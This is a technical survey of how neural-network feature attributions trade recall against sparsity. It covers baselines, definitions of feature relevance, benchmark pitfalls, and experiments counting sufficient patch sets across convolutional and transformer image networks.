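# Recall versus sparsity in feature attribution across neural network architectures

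## What a feature attribution is, and the two demands made on it

A feature attribution is a set of scores measuring how much each part of a neural network's input, called a feature, contributed to one particular prediction. In a photograph, the features are pixels or small square patches of pixels; in a sentence, they are words or fragments of words; in a hospital recording, each feature is the reading of one sensor at one time step. When a network labels a brain scan "tumour", an attribution gives every pixel a score, and a heat map of these scores drawn over the scan is called a saliency map. A doctor can use the map to check whether the network relied on the tumour or on something beside it. Engineers use such maps to find faults in the network.

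People want these scores to identify every feature that mattered, which is usually called recall, and to concentrate on a few features, which is called sparsity. An auditor looking for traces of a forbidden variable needs recall, while a clinician with only a minute to spare needs sparsity. How much the two demands conflict depends partly on the network, because networks differ in how many features they use to make decisions.

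### How the methods assign scores

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution for a network treated as a function f. The function turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into an output between 0 and 1, such as the network's confidence in one class. An attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to f(x), relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is a second input that stands for the absence of whatever the network responds to.

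The simplest method takes the gradient, aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly. It takes little compute, but it can miss features that mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the entire output.

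Integrated gradients, their remedy, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 over the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 over the rest, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. In general, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximates the integral.

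Occlusion replaces one feature or patch with the baseline, runs the network again and records the drop in output, so it needs no gradients. Its weakness is that it can miss redundant features. If either of two features would be enough alone, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, handle redundancy by brute force. The method starts from the baseline, adds the real features one at a time in some order, and records how much the output changes when feature i is added. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of that change over all possible orders. Because d features have d! orders, practitioners sample a few. Even sampling is slow, because a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network for an image of 100 × 100 pixels.

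A fitted mask is meant to destroy the prediction while covering as little of the image as possible. An optimiser gives each pixel a value zᵢ between 0 (leave the pixel alone) and 1 (replace it with the baseline) to minimise f(masked x) + λ Σ zᵢ, usually with an extra term that favours smooth masks. The method therefore includes a preference for few features, and the user sets the strength of that preference by choosing λ.

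Two of these methods can mark different numbers of features for the same function and input without either being wrong. One example is f = min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which limits the output because it is the smaller input. Shapley values split the credit equally between the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example, called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

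### Why removing a feature needs a baseline

Every method above except the plain gradient compares the input with a version that has part of it missing. Most networks cannot accept such a version. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a convolutional network needs a complete image and cannot skip a missing region. "Removing" a pixel therefore means overwriting it with black, grey, noise, a blur, or some other value that the experimenter hopes is neutral.

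A baseline of zero often doesn't represent a missing input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a medical network that takes blood sugar as one of its inputs. Zero is the customary baseline, but a blood sugar of zero would be fatal. If a patient's record did contain a zero, integrated gradients would give blood sugar a score of exactly zero, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) vanishes. For the same reason, the black parts of a killer whale score zero when the baseline is a black image. A blurred baseline avoids this problem but tends to favour pixels that differ from their neighbours.

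The baseline can also change how many features receive any credit. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients returns (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0), and each attribution is correct for its own baseline. For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) requires at least that the network's output for the class be close to neutral at the baseline. It argues for going further and using counterfactual baselines, because disease may be only a subtle change in normal tissue.

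Unnatural replacements cause a second problem. A scan with black squares in it resembles nothing in the training data, and that alone may change the network's output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant regions flips the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. An occlusion score would wrongly treat those regions as evidence of a tumour.

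*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether common baselines remove information and keep the altered image close to the network's training data. None did both. The paper introduces a baseline, fitted to each network, that improves the trade-off. It also compares more than fifteen attribution methods by deletion score, which measures how fast the network's output falls as pixels are replaced with baseline values, starting with the highest-scored. A faster fall earns a better score. The ranking of the methods, including which came first, changed with the baseline.

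Even in a linear model, f = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, the best ranking of features depends on how they are perturbed. Setting feature i to zero removes wᵢxᵢ from the output, so the best ranking orders features by that product, as integrated gradients and occlusion do. Adding random noise to feature i changes the output in proportion to wᵢ alone, so the plain gradient gives the best ranking.

### The networks under comparison

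A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so each unit in the first layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels. Later layers combine these neighbourhoods into larger ones. A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can influence it.

A temporal convolutional network does the same along a time series. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) describes a version in which the output at time t depends only on readings from t and earlier, and the filters skip over readings, with gaps that widen from layer to layer. Three layers with filters of width 3 and spacings of 1, 2 and 4 cover 15 time steps. Older readings have no influence on the output, even if an attribution method gives them a nonzero score.

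The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that processes one time step after another and carries a summary, the hidden state, forward. Three gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1, control how much new input enters, how much old content is kept and how much reaches the output. The whole past is available in principle, but information from early readings has to be preserved through every later step.

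A transformer's central operation, self-attention, computes for each position a weighted sum over all positions, with weights that depend on their content. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) compared how many steps a signal needs to travel between the two most distant positions in a sequence of length n. The number is constant with self-attention, on the order of log n with dilated convolutions, and on the order of n in a recurrent network. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to images by cutting them into patches and treating each patch as a word. A network that can combine every patch may still base its decision on only a few of them.

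A normalization layer rescales the signals inside a network to a steady range, using statistics from a batch of examples (batch normalization) or from a single example (layer normalization). Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) found that normalization, distillation from a convolutional teacher and, to a lesser extent, receptive field all affect how widely an image network spreads its decision across an image. The paper judged this spread by the smallest sets of image patches that preserve the network's confidence.

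How part of an input can be removed also depends on the architecture. A vision transformer takes an image as a set of patches, so an experimenter can leave some out. Jain and colleagues did this with a transformer and blacked out the same patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With a quarter of the image gone, the ResNet's predictions had largely lost any relation to the picture (it labelled a flatworm a "jigsaw puzzle"), while the transformer still predicted the original class or something close to it. But the two networks underwent different operations, and the vision transformer in Sridhar and colleagues' brain-scan example failed when patches were blacked out. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from dropping patches, which only the transformer allows. Retraining the ResNet on images with half their patches missing also made its predictions much steadier.

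### Recall, precision and the arithmetic of a short list

Suppose r features are relevant, meaning that a good attribution should find them, and the reader sees the k features with the highest scores. Let h be the number of relevant features the reader sees. Recall is h/r, the share of relevant features that the reader sees. Precision is h/k, the share of the features seen that are relevant. Since h cannot exceed r or k, recall is at most k/r and precision is at most r/k.

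These ceilings apply even to a perfect attribution method. If fifty features are relevant and the display can show only five, recall is at most 0.10.

| Features shown (k) | Highest recall, r = 50 | Highest precision, r = 50 | Highest recall, r = 5 | Highest precision, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
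| 200 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

An attribution can be both short and complete when five features are relevant, but not when fifty are. A fixed list length also makes recall depend on the network, since a list of five can include every feature one network relied on but only a tenth of those another relied on.

Sparsity is a property of the full set of scores, before any are removed. An attribution that puts 90% of its weight on three pixels is sparse, while one that spreads its weight evenly over fifty pixels is not, even if only five of them are shown.

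### Where the question comes from

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) briefly raised the matter in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, while explaining how they would score attributions on synthetic time series. A common test masks the top-scored features and checks whether the network's accuracy falls. If it doesn't, they noted, the attribution may have picked the wrong features, or the remaining features may have been enough for the network to make its prediction. They added, "Some neural architectures tend to use more feature information when making a prediction". They thought this might be desirable where importance shifts over time and the goal is to detect every relevant feature, but unsuitable where people prefer sparse explanations. They therefore chose to measure precision and recall directly rather than rely on the loss of accuracy.

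The remark that such architectures have "more recall" conflates three quantities that can differ: how many features the network uses, how many of those the attribution finds, and how many the reader sees.

An earlier experiment shows how far use and coverage can diverge. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs on noise with 100 features over 100 time steps, and placed the only signal that separated the two classes in a known block of time. They then measured the overlap between the gradient's saliency map and the true signal on a scale from 0 to 1. With the signal in steps 0 to 30, the LSTM's accuracy was 53.4%, barely better than guessing, and the overlap was 0.000. With the signal in steps 30 to 70, accuracy was 98.6%, and the overlap was again 0.000. The first network had hardly learned to use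 the signal, but the second must have used it, since nothing else in the data separated the classes. The measure is harsh, as overlaps were low throughout this experiment (the best model in the middle-block test, an LSTM with an added attention mechanism, reached 0.124), but the two saliency scores alone could not distinguish the networks.

The scores for early readings fade towards zero because the gradient must pass back through every later time step to reach them, and at each step the LSTM's forget gate multiplies it by a number below 1. If the gate stays at 0.9 for sixty steps, about 0.002 of the original gradient remains. The network can still classify correctly using the information left in its hidden state.

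Showing fewer features can reduce recall even when the network and the attribution stay the same. Suppose a network uses fifty features, and an attribution's top fifty scores include thirty of them, giving a recall of 0.60. If the list shows only the top five, recall is at most 0.10. The twenty features missing from the top fifty rank lower, mixed in with features the network didn't use, so finding them requires an even longer list or a better attribution.

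## Deciding which features count as relevant

Recall depends on which features count as relevant, because those features make up its denominator. In the last example, recall was 0.60 with fifty features counted as relevant because the network used them. The same list would have scored differently if only the features whose removal would change the prediction had counted, or if every feature that carries information about the label had counted, whether or not the network used it.

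Four definitions of a relevant feature are in common use. To state them, let f(S) be the network's output when the features in a set S keep their real values and all others take their baseline values.

- A feature carries signal if knowing its value changes the probability of the label, at least for someone who also knows certain other features. This depends on the data alone, and no network comes into it.
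- The network uses a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output for some input. For one particular input there is a narrower version: feature i contributes if adding it to at least one set S changes f(S).
- A feature is necessary to a prediction if removing it from the complete input changes the prediction.
- A set S is sufficient if f(S) gives the same prediction as the complete input. A feature can then count as relevant because it belongs to a smallest sufficient set, of which there may be several.

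### OR, AND and a weighted sum

Two toy networks show how much these definitions can differ. Each has two inputs, and the input to explain is (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The OR network outputs 1 if either input is 1. Each feature is therefore sufficient alone and neither is necessary, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. The AND network outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so both features are necessary and only the two together are sufficient.

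With two features, the Shapley value of the first is

½ [f({1}) − f(∅)] + ½ [f({1,2}) − f({2})]

For OR this is ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½. For AND it is ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½. By symmetry the second feature also gets ½ in both networks. Someone who sees only the scores (½, ½) can't tell whether either feature alone would have been enough for the prediction or both were necessary.

A third example comes from *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020). The model outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, and the input is (1, 1, 1), which gives a sum of 0.6. Removing x₁ lowers the sum to 0.2 and flips the output. Removing either x₂ or x₃ lowers it to exactly 0.5, so the output stays at 1. Only x₁ is necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because it contributes only 0.4 on its own. The smallest sufficient sets are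 {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. All three features contribute, and with a baseline of zero their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Now suppose an attribution names x₁ and nothing else. Its recall in the three examples would be as follows.

| Features that count as relevant | OR | AND | Sum with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Those that are necessary | undefined (there are none) | 1/2 | 1 |
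| Members of any smallest sufficient set | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Members of the smallest sufficient set closest to the answer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last two rows differ because a prediction can have several smallest sufficient sets. In the OR network, either {x₁} or {x₂} is enough to produce the prediction. If an experimenter had chosen {x₂} beforehand as the relevant set, the answer {x₁} would have a recall of zero.

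Without the threshold, the output is the sum, 0.6, and removing any feature lowers it. Every feature is therefore necessary in the strict sense, while sufficiency depends on how much of the output a set has to preserve. At 65%, x₁ alone is enough (0.4 out of 0.6). At 80%, a sufficient set needs x₁ and one other feature, and at 90% it needs all three. As the requirement rises, the recall of the one-feature answer, measured against the closest sufficient set, drops from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, though the model and the attribution stay the same.

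One can also put the cut-off on the weights. For linear models, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) counts a feature as relevant if the absolute value of its weight exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.05 makes all three features relevant, so recall is 1/3, while a threshold of 0.2 leaves only x₁, so recall is 1. This definition describes the model as a whole, so a feature with a large weight counts as relevant even for an input where its value is zero and it adds nothing to the output.

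### Strong and weak relevance

Researchers in feature selection, the task of choosing which columns of a dataset to train on, faced the same ambiguity decades earlier. In *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, Kohavi and John (1997) applied four existing definitions of relevance to a problem with five binary features. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, X₅ is always the opposite of X₃, and the label is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ. Under one definition, all five features were relevant, and under another, none were. Under the other two, only X₁ was relevant, although X₁ helps predict the label only when X₂ or X₄ is also known.

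Kohavi and John solved this by distinguishing two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it makes even the best possible classifier worse. Formally, for some values that can occur, the probability of the label given all the features differs from its probability given all the features except this one. A feature is weakly relevant if it fails that test but adds information to some smaller set of features. In the example, X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant because each can replace the other, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. Strong relevance is the dataset-level counterpart of being necessary to a prediction, while weakly relevant features resemble the two inputs of the OR network.

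A relevant feature may be useless to a particular learning algorithm. Kohavi and John considered the label "(X₁ and X₂) or X₃", with all combinations of values equally likely. An algorithm that can learn only rules that join features with "and" does best by using X₃ alone, which is right 87.5% of the time, even though all three features are strongly relevant. They also warned against automatically preferring the smallest set of features that determines the label. In a table of patients that includes social security numbers, an algorithm that did this would select only the social security number, because it identifies every patient in the training data, and would predict very badly for new patients.

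In *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (2007), Nilsson, Peña and colleagues turned the distinction into two problems. The minimal-optimal problem is to find the smallest set of features that allows the best possible classification. The all-relevant problem is to find every feature that is strongly or weakly relevant. Their motive for the second was gene expression analysis, in which biologists want to know which genes take part in a disease. A classifier favours genes with a clean signal. Transcription factors are often implicated in cancer, but they tend to be present in such small amounts that they are hard to measure, so a minimal-optimal search could easily leave them out.

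In one example, ten features form five pairs. The first feature in each pair follows the label with some noise, and the second is a noisy copy of the first. The copy adds no information about the label once the first is known, so the best classifier sums the five originals and takes the sign. A list of those five features has a recall of 1 against the minimal-optimal set, which contains only them, and 0.5 against the all-relevant set, which contains all ten.

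Nilsson and colleagues proved that the minimal-optimal set contains only strongly relevant features, provided that the data have enough noise for every combination of values to be possible. They also corrected Kohavi and John's claim that the best classifier must use every strongly relevant feature. Suppose the only feature, X, lies between 0 and 1, and the probability of a positive label is X/2. Knowing X changes that probability, so X is strongly relevant. But the probability never rises above one half, so the best classifier always predicts a negative label without using X. If the task is instead to estimate the probability itself, the claim holds, because an ideal estimate depends on every strongly relevant feature. So explaining a network's confidence can require more features than explaining only which class it predicted.

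The all-relevant problem is the much harder of the two. A feature's connection to the label may be detectable only when the feature is considered together with one particular set of other features, and Nilsson and colleagues proved that this can be any set. In the worst case, checking one feature out of thirty means trying all 2²⁹ sets of the others, about 537 million. Nilsson and colleagues also gave two fast algorithms that find all the relevant features, but only under further assumptions about the data.

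### From a dataset to one prediction

An attribution explains what one trained network did with one input, so the network is not retrained when a baseline value replaces a feature. In feature selection, by contrast, one can remove a column and retrain the model, which may then learn to use another column instead. Whether a feature is necessary in attribution therefore depends on the network, the input and the baseline, and a second network trained on the same data might not need it.

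A feature's relevance also varies between inputs. In the OR network, x₁ is necessary at (1, 0), contributes without being necessary at (1, 1), and contributes nothing at (0, 1), where it equals the baseline. Feature selection over a whole dataset would classify x₁ as relevant without distinguishing these cases.

Features in real predictions are rarely as clearly necessary or sufficient as those in the toy examples, so Mothilal and colleagues measured both properties by degree. They tested two attribution methods on 200 cases from each of three income and credit datasets. SHAP approximates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. To measure necessity, they used a search program to change one of the three top-ranked features and counted how often this could flip the decision. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, used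 the program to change all the others, and checked whether the decision became harder to flip.

On the twenty-feature German-Credit dataset, changing a single top-three feature produced the requested flips less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the seventeen lower-ranked features almost always succeeded. Freezing a top feature made almost no difference on that dataset or on Adult-Income. Seventeen features give a search more room than one, so the contrast doesn't prove that the rankings were wrong. But Mothilal and colleagues would have scored the same rankings very differently depending on whether they wanted contributing, necessary or sufficient features. On LendingClub, by contrast, a single feature, the grade that the lender gives each loan, dominated the model, and changing LIME's top-ranked feature alone was nearly always enough to find one flipped decision.

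### When the planted answer is not the network's answer

Experimenters often avoid these difficulties by building data in which they choose exactly which features carry the signal. They train a network on the data and use those features as the ground truth for scoring attributions. However, this doesn't establish which features the network uses.

Suppose an experimenter adds a white square to both the left and right corners of every positive image, and the network learns to use only the left one. A perfectly faithful attribution highlights only the left square, so its recall is 0.5 if the benchmark counts both squares as relevant. A poor method that highlights anything bright gets 1.0 and ranks higher.

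A model can be highly accurate while using only some of the planted features. Ismail and colleagues' accurate LSTM may have used only part of the planted block, so if the saliency map had overlapped with half of the block, rather than none of it as they measured, the map would not necessarily have failed.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, questioned a published benchmark's assumption about which features were relevant. The benchmark paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. Its designers held that a correct attribution should focus solely on the background, because a network could classify the images from the background alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate when given only the background, only the animal, or both, so an attribution that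 highlighted the dog could have been correct.

Their own method weakens the link between the images' original content and their labels, then adds a new feature that predicts the labels. For a task with two classes, it keeps each image's original label with probability r and flips it otherwise. A network that relies on the original content can then have an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5, the labels are random and the original content doesn't help predict them. Next, the method alters part of the image according to the new label, for instance by adding a watermark to the positive images only. Any network whose expected accuracy exceeds max(r, 1 − r) must be using the alteration.

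The target region must include every place where an alteration might have appeared. If positive images carry a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a network can label an image negative because the top edge has no watermark. An attribution that highlights that edge is correct, but it would count as an error in a benchmark that accepted only the visible watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the union of all the altered regions.

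For values of r above 0.5, the network can legitimately divide its reliance between old and new features, and Shapley values give a lower bound on the share of the new ones. Let a(S) be the network's accuracy when only the features in S are available, M the altered features and O the original ones. The value of M is

½ [a(M) − a(∅) + a(M ∪ O) − a(O)]

For a perfect network, a(M) and a(M ∪ O) are 1, a(∅) is 0.5 and a(O) is at most r. The altered region M should therefore receive at least 1.5 − r of the total credit for M and O, which is at least 70% when r = 0.8.

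Zhou and colleagues used this procedure to train 100 convolutional networks to separate similar bird species, with r = 0.5 and five kinds of alteration, including blurring, a shift in hue and a watermark. In 70% of the runs, test accuracy was above 95%. Those networks depended almost entirely on the altered region, so an accurate attribution would have put nearly all its weight there. None of the five attribution methods did this consistently. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69% of its weight inside altered regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have put about 40% there.

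The guarantee applies only to the region as a whole, so a network might identify a watermark by its first letter alone. Zhou and colleagues scored image attributions by the share of weight inside the region, so an attribution that picked out only that letter would still get full marks. This score is closer to precision than to recall. The same problem arose when they altered beer reviews, changing every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Any single article then reveals the label and the others are redundant, as in an OR of many inputs. They therefore required a short selection of words to include at least one article, and treated finding all the articles as desirable.

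### What went wrong with graph benchmarks

Graph neural networks take as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a popular kind of benchmark, researchers plant a small pattern, or motif, in a random graph and count the whole motif as relevant. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, listed several ways such a benchmark can give an attribution method a misleading score, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises them.

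A network can ignore features labelled as relevant if it treats one class as the default answer. If graphs of class 0 contain motif A and graphs of class 1 contain motif B, the network can look only for B and answer 0 whenever it is absent. Motif A then plays no part in any prediction, so if it is labelled as relevant, a faithful attribution has a recall of zero on every graph of class 0. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) observed such a default in *DT+GNN* on BA-2Motifs, a widely used benchmark of this type. They could see it because they had converted their network into a series of decision trees that a person can read step by step.

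Redundant evidence is another problem, because a network may need only part of a motif to make the right prediction. The usual example is a "house" of five nodes, a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle alone leads to the right prediction. If the network recognises only the triangle, a perfect attribution finds three of the five planted nodes, for a recall of 0.60. If it recognises only the square, recall is 0.80. Two networks with the same accuracy and equally good attributions would therefore differ in recall simply because the benchmark counts all five nodes as relevant.

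Scores can also be too high. In some benchmarks the relevant nodes are the nearest neighbours of the node being classified, so a method can find them without using the network. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) found that PageRank, a measure of how central a node is in a graph, almost always beat purpose-built explanation methods on the early synthetic benchmarks. PageRank depends only on the graph, so its success there can't be evidence of faithfulness to the network.

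Finally, the problem may lie in the network. A network that has learned the task badly may not use the motif at all. Some architectures also mix information from the motif with information from its surroundings, so no attribution could isolate the motif.

Faber and colleagues still preferred planted data to the main alternative, which is to remove the supposedly relevant part of a real graph and see whether the prediction changes. Like occlusion, that test wrongly counts redundant motifs as irrelevant, and it produces graphs unlike any in the training data. Faber and colleagues designed three new synthetic benchmarks to avoid the pitfalls they had listed. No method they tested did well on all three.

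### Which definition fits which question

The right definition depends on what the person reading the attribution wants to find out.

| Question | Features to count as relevant | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Which measurements are connected with the disease? | All that carry signal, strongly or weakly | A faithful attribution for one network will miss signal that the network doesn't use |
| Did this variable play any part in the decision? | All that contribute | Removing features one at a time misses redundant ones |
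| What would have changed the decision? | Those that are necessary | There may be none, which leaves recall undefined |
| What was enough to produce the decision? | The members of one smallest sufficient set | Several sets may be equally good, so an answer that matches any of them should get full marks |
| Does an attribution method work? | Those that the network demonstrably uses | A planted feature qualifies only if the network couldn't have succeeded without it |

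## Measuring how many input features a decision rests on

An experimenter can measure how many input features a network's decision rests on without using an attribution method, by hiding most of the input and finding how much must stay visible for the network to remain confident. This avoids confusing the number of features the network uses with the number an attribution method finds.

Jiang and colleagues compared how many input features a decision rests on in thirteen image networks and six modified versions. They used 5,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They posted the comparison in 2022 and published it in 2024.

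### Counting sufficient sets of patches

For one image and one network, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network on the whole image, and note the class it predicts and its confidence in that class.
2. Cut the image into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches. To test a set of patches, keep those patches and replace the others with a heavily blurred copy of the image.
3. Search for sets that keep at least 90% of the original confidence. There are 2⁴⁹ possible sets, about 563 trillion, so the search is a beam search of width 5, which pursues only the five most promising sets at each stage. A set qualifies if no smaller set inside it also reaches 90%.
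4. Delete patches from each qualifying set one at a time, and run the network on every subset that results. Stop following a branch once confidence falls below 50% of the original.
5. Count the subsets that kept at least 50%.

A qualifying set is a minimal sufficient explanation (MSE), and one image usually has several. The subsets counted in the last step are sub-explanations.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can handle missing patches. A compositional network loses confidence gradually as patches are removed from an MSE, so many subsets of the MSE still preserve half of the network's confidence. A disjunctive network loses confidence quickly when an MSE is incomplete, but it can decide from any of several small MSEs, much like the OR network with its two interchangeable inputs.

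| Network | Type | MSEs per image | Patches per MSE | Sub-explanations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, with design ideas from transformers | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

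The MSEs differ little in size. On average, between 12% and 16% of the patches were enough for each of the five networks. The number of sub-explanations varied much more, and was 24 times as high for Swin-T as for ResNet50. Swin-T had so many subsets to test that each image took 765 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for ResNet50.

These are averages, and Jiang and colleagues warn that any of the networks can behave either way on a particular image. But the averages seem stable. When they trained some of the networks three times from different random starting points, Swin-T averaged 6,349 sub-explanations with a standard deviation of 488, and the distilled DeiT-S averaged 432 with a standard deviation of 65.

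The training recipe matters as well as the architecture. Three versions of ResNet50 trained with modern data augmentation (random distortions of the training images) had between 9.5 and 11 MSEs per image, up from 6.76 for the original, and each MSE was about one patch smaller.

### Normalization, receptive field and distillation

ConvNeXt-T uses convolutions and has small MSEs, but it has nearly as many sub-explanations as the transformer Swin-T, so the results don't divide simply between convolutional networks and transformers. To find out why, Jiang and colleagues changed one design element at a time in ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T and retrained them.

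Shrinking the receptive field, by giving ConvNeXt-T smaller filters and Swin-T smaller attention windows in its early stages, reduced the number of sub-explanations by about 40%, from 5,360 to 3,090 in ConvNeXt-T and from 7,268 to 4,276 in Swin-T. Replacing layer normalization with batch normalization in these modified networks cut the counts by a further 78%, to 673 and 943. Group normalization, which rescales several channels together, raised them to 7,477 and 7,039. A channel is the output of one learned filter, or pattern detector, across the image. Accuracy stayed between 80.6% and 82.1% throughout.

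Their explanation is that batch normalization rescales each channel separately, while layer and group normalization rescale channels together. With batch normalization, a few channels can therefore grow very strong and dominate the prediction, so losing the patch that activates one of them greatly reduces the network's confidence. Activations in the last block of each network fit this explanation: the strongest channels stood out much more under batch normalization. But this is only a correlation, because nobody suppressed the dominant channels to see whether the sub-explanations came back.

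Normalization alone doesn't determine how many sub-explanations a model has. The distilled DeiT-S still uses layer normalization, but after learning from a convolutional teacher it had about a fifth as many sub-explanations as the ordinary version. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe the effect of normalization as a preference that develops during training and that other influences can override.

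### Larger sets have more subsets

A set of n patches has 2ⁿ − 2 proper non-empty subsets. That is 62 for six patches, 254 for eight and 4,094 for twelve, so a network with slightly larger MSEs could have far more sub-explanations without being any more compositional.

Suppose an MSE keeps 90% of the original confidence, and each of its patches contributes an equal share. With eight patches, each is worth 11.25 points, so up to three can be removed before confidence drops below 50%. That gives 8 + 28 + 56 = 92 sub-explanations. With twelve patches, each is worth 7.5 points, so up to five can be removed, which gives 1,585 sub-explanations. Confidence falls at the same rate relative to the share of patches removed in both cases, but the network with the twelve-patch MSE has 17 times as many sub-explanations. As a share of all proper subsets, the two counts are almost the same, at 36% and 39%.

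Jiang and colleagues compared raw counts and did not correct for this. Their averages allow a rough check. The number of MSEs times 2ⁿ − 2, where n is the average MSE size, gives an estimate of how many subsets each network had available. The table compares the ratio of these estimates with the ratio of the actual counts.

| Comparison | Ratio of available subsets | Ratio of sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|
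| Swin-T to ResNet50 | 2.2 | 24 |
| ConvNeXt-T to ResNet50 | 0.7 | 18 |
| DeiT-S to distilled DeiT-S | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T with small filters, layer to batch normalization | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T with small filters, group to layer normalization | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The comparison of layer and batch normalization is the least affected by differences in MSE size. Both versions of the network had 9.31 MSEs per image, of almost equal average size (6.56 and 6.50 patches), so average size can't explain why one had nearly five times as many sub-explanations. MSE size could account for most of the difference in the distillation comparison, and for most of the advantage of group over layer normalization.

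The check is rough because it uses the average set size, while the largest sets have most of the subsets. Ten MSEs of six patches have 620 proper subsets in total. Nine MSEs of five patches and one of fourteen have almost the same average size, but 16,652 proper subsets. Large MSEs probably raised the totals in the experiment too, because Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T had more sub-explanations than their average set sizes would allow (7,268 against about 2,280, and 5,360 against about 700). Overlapping MSEs may also have added to the totals if their shared subsets were counted more than once. It would be safer to calculate the share of each MSE's subsets that keep half of the confidence, and compare these shares between networks for MSEs of the same size.

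### When a blanked region passes for lost evidence

Missingness bias is the systematic error that arises when the replacement for a removed patch isn't neutral, and it affects some networks more than others.

An invented example shows how sensitivity to blank areas could look like a difference in spread. Two networks rely equally on the same six patches, which would be enough for full confidence in both if blank patches had no effect. But the second network loses one percentage point of confidence for each blank patch. With only the six patches visible, the other 43 are blank, so its confidence falls to 57%. It needs 39 visible patches to get back to 90%. The procedure would then give an MSE of six patches for the first network and 39 for the second, although both base their decision on the same evidence.

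When Jiang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with uniform grey as the replacement instead of a blur, sub-explanations fell from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet50. Swin-T's count dropped from about 24 times ResNet50's to about six times. Swin-T's MSEs were larger than ResNet50's with the blur but smaller with grey (6.99 patches against 7.65), so whether Swin-T appears to need more of the image than ResNet50 depends on which replacement is used.

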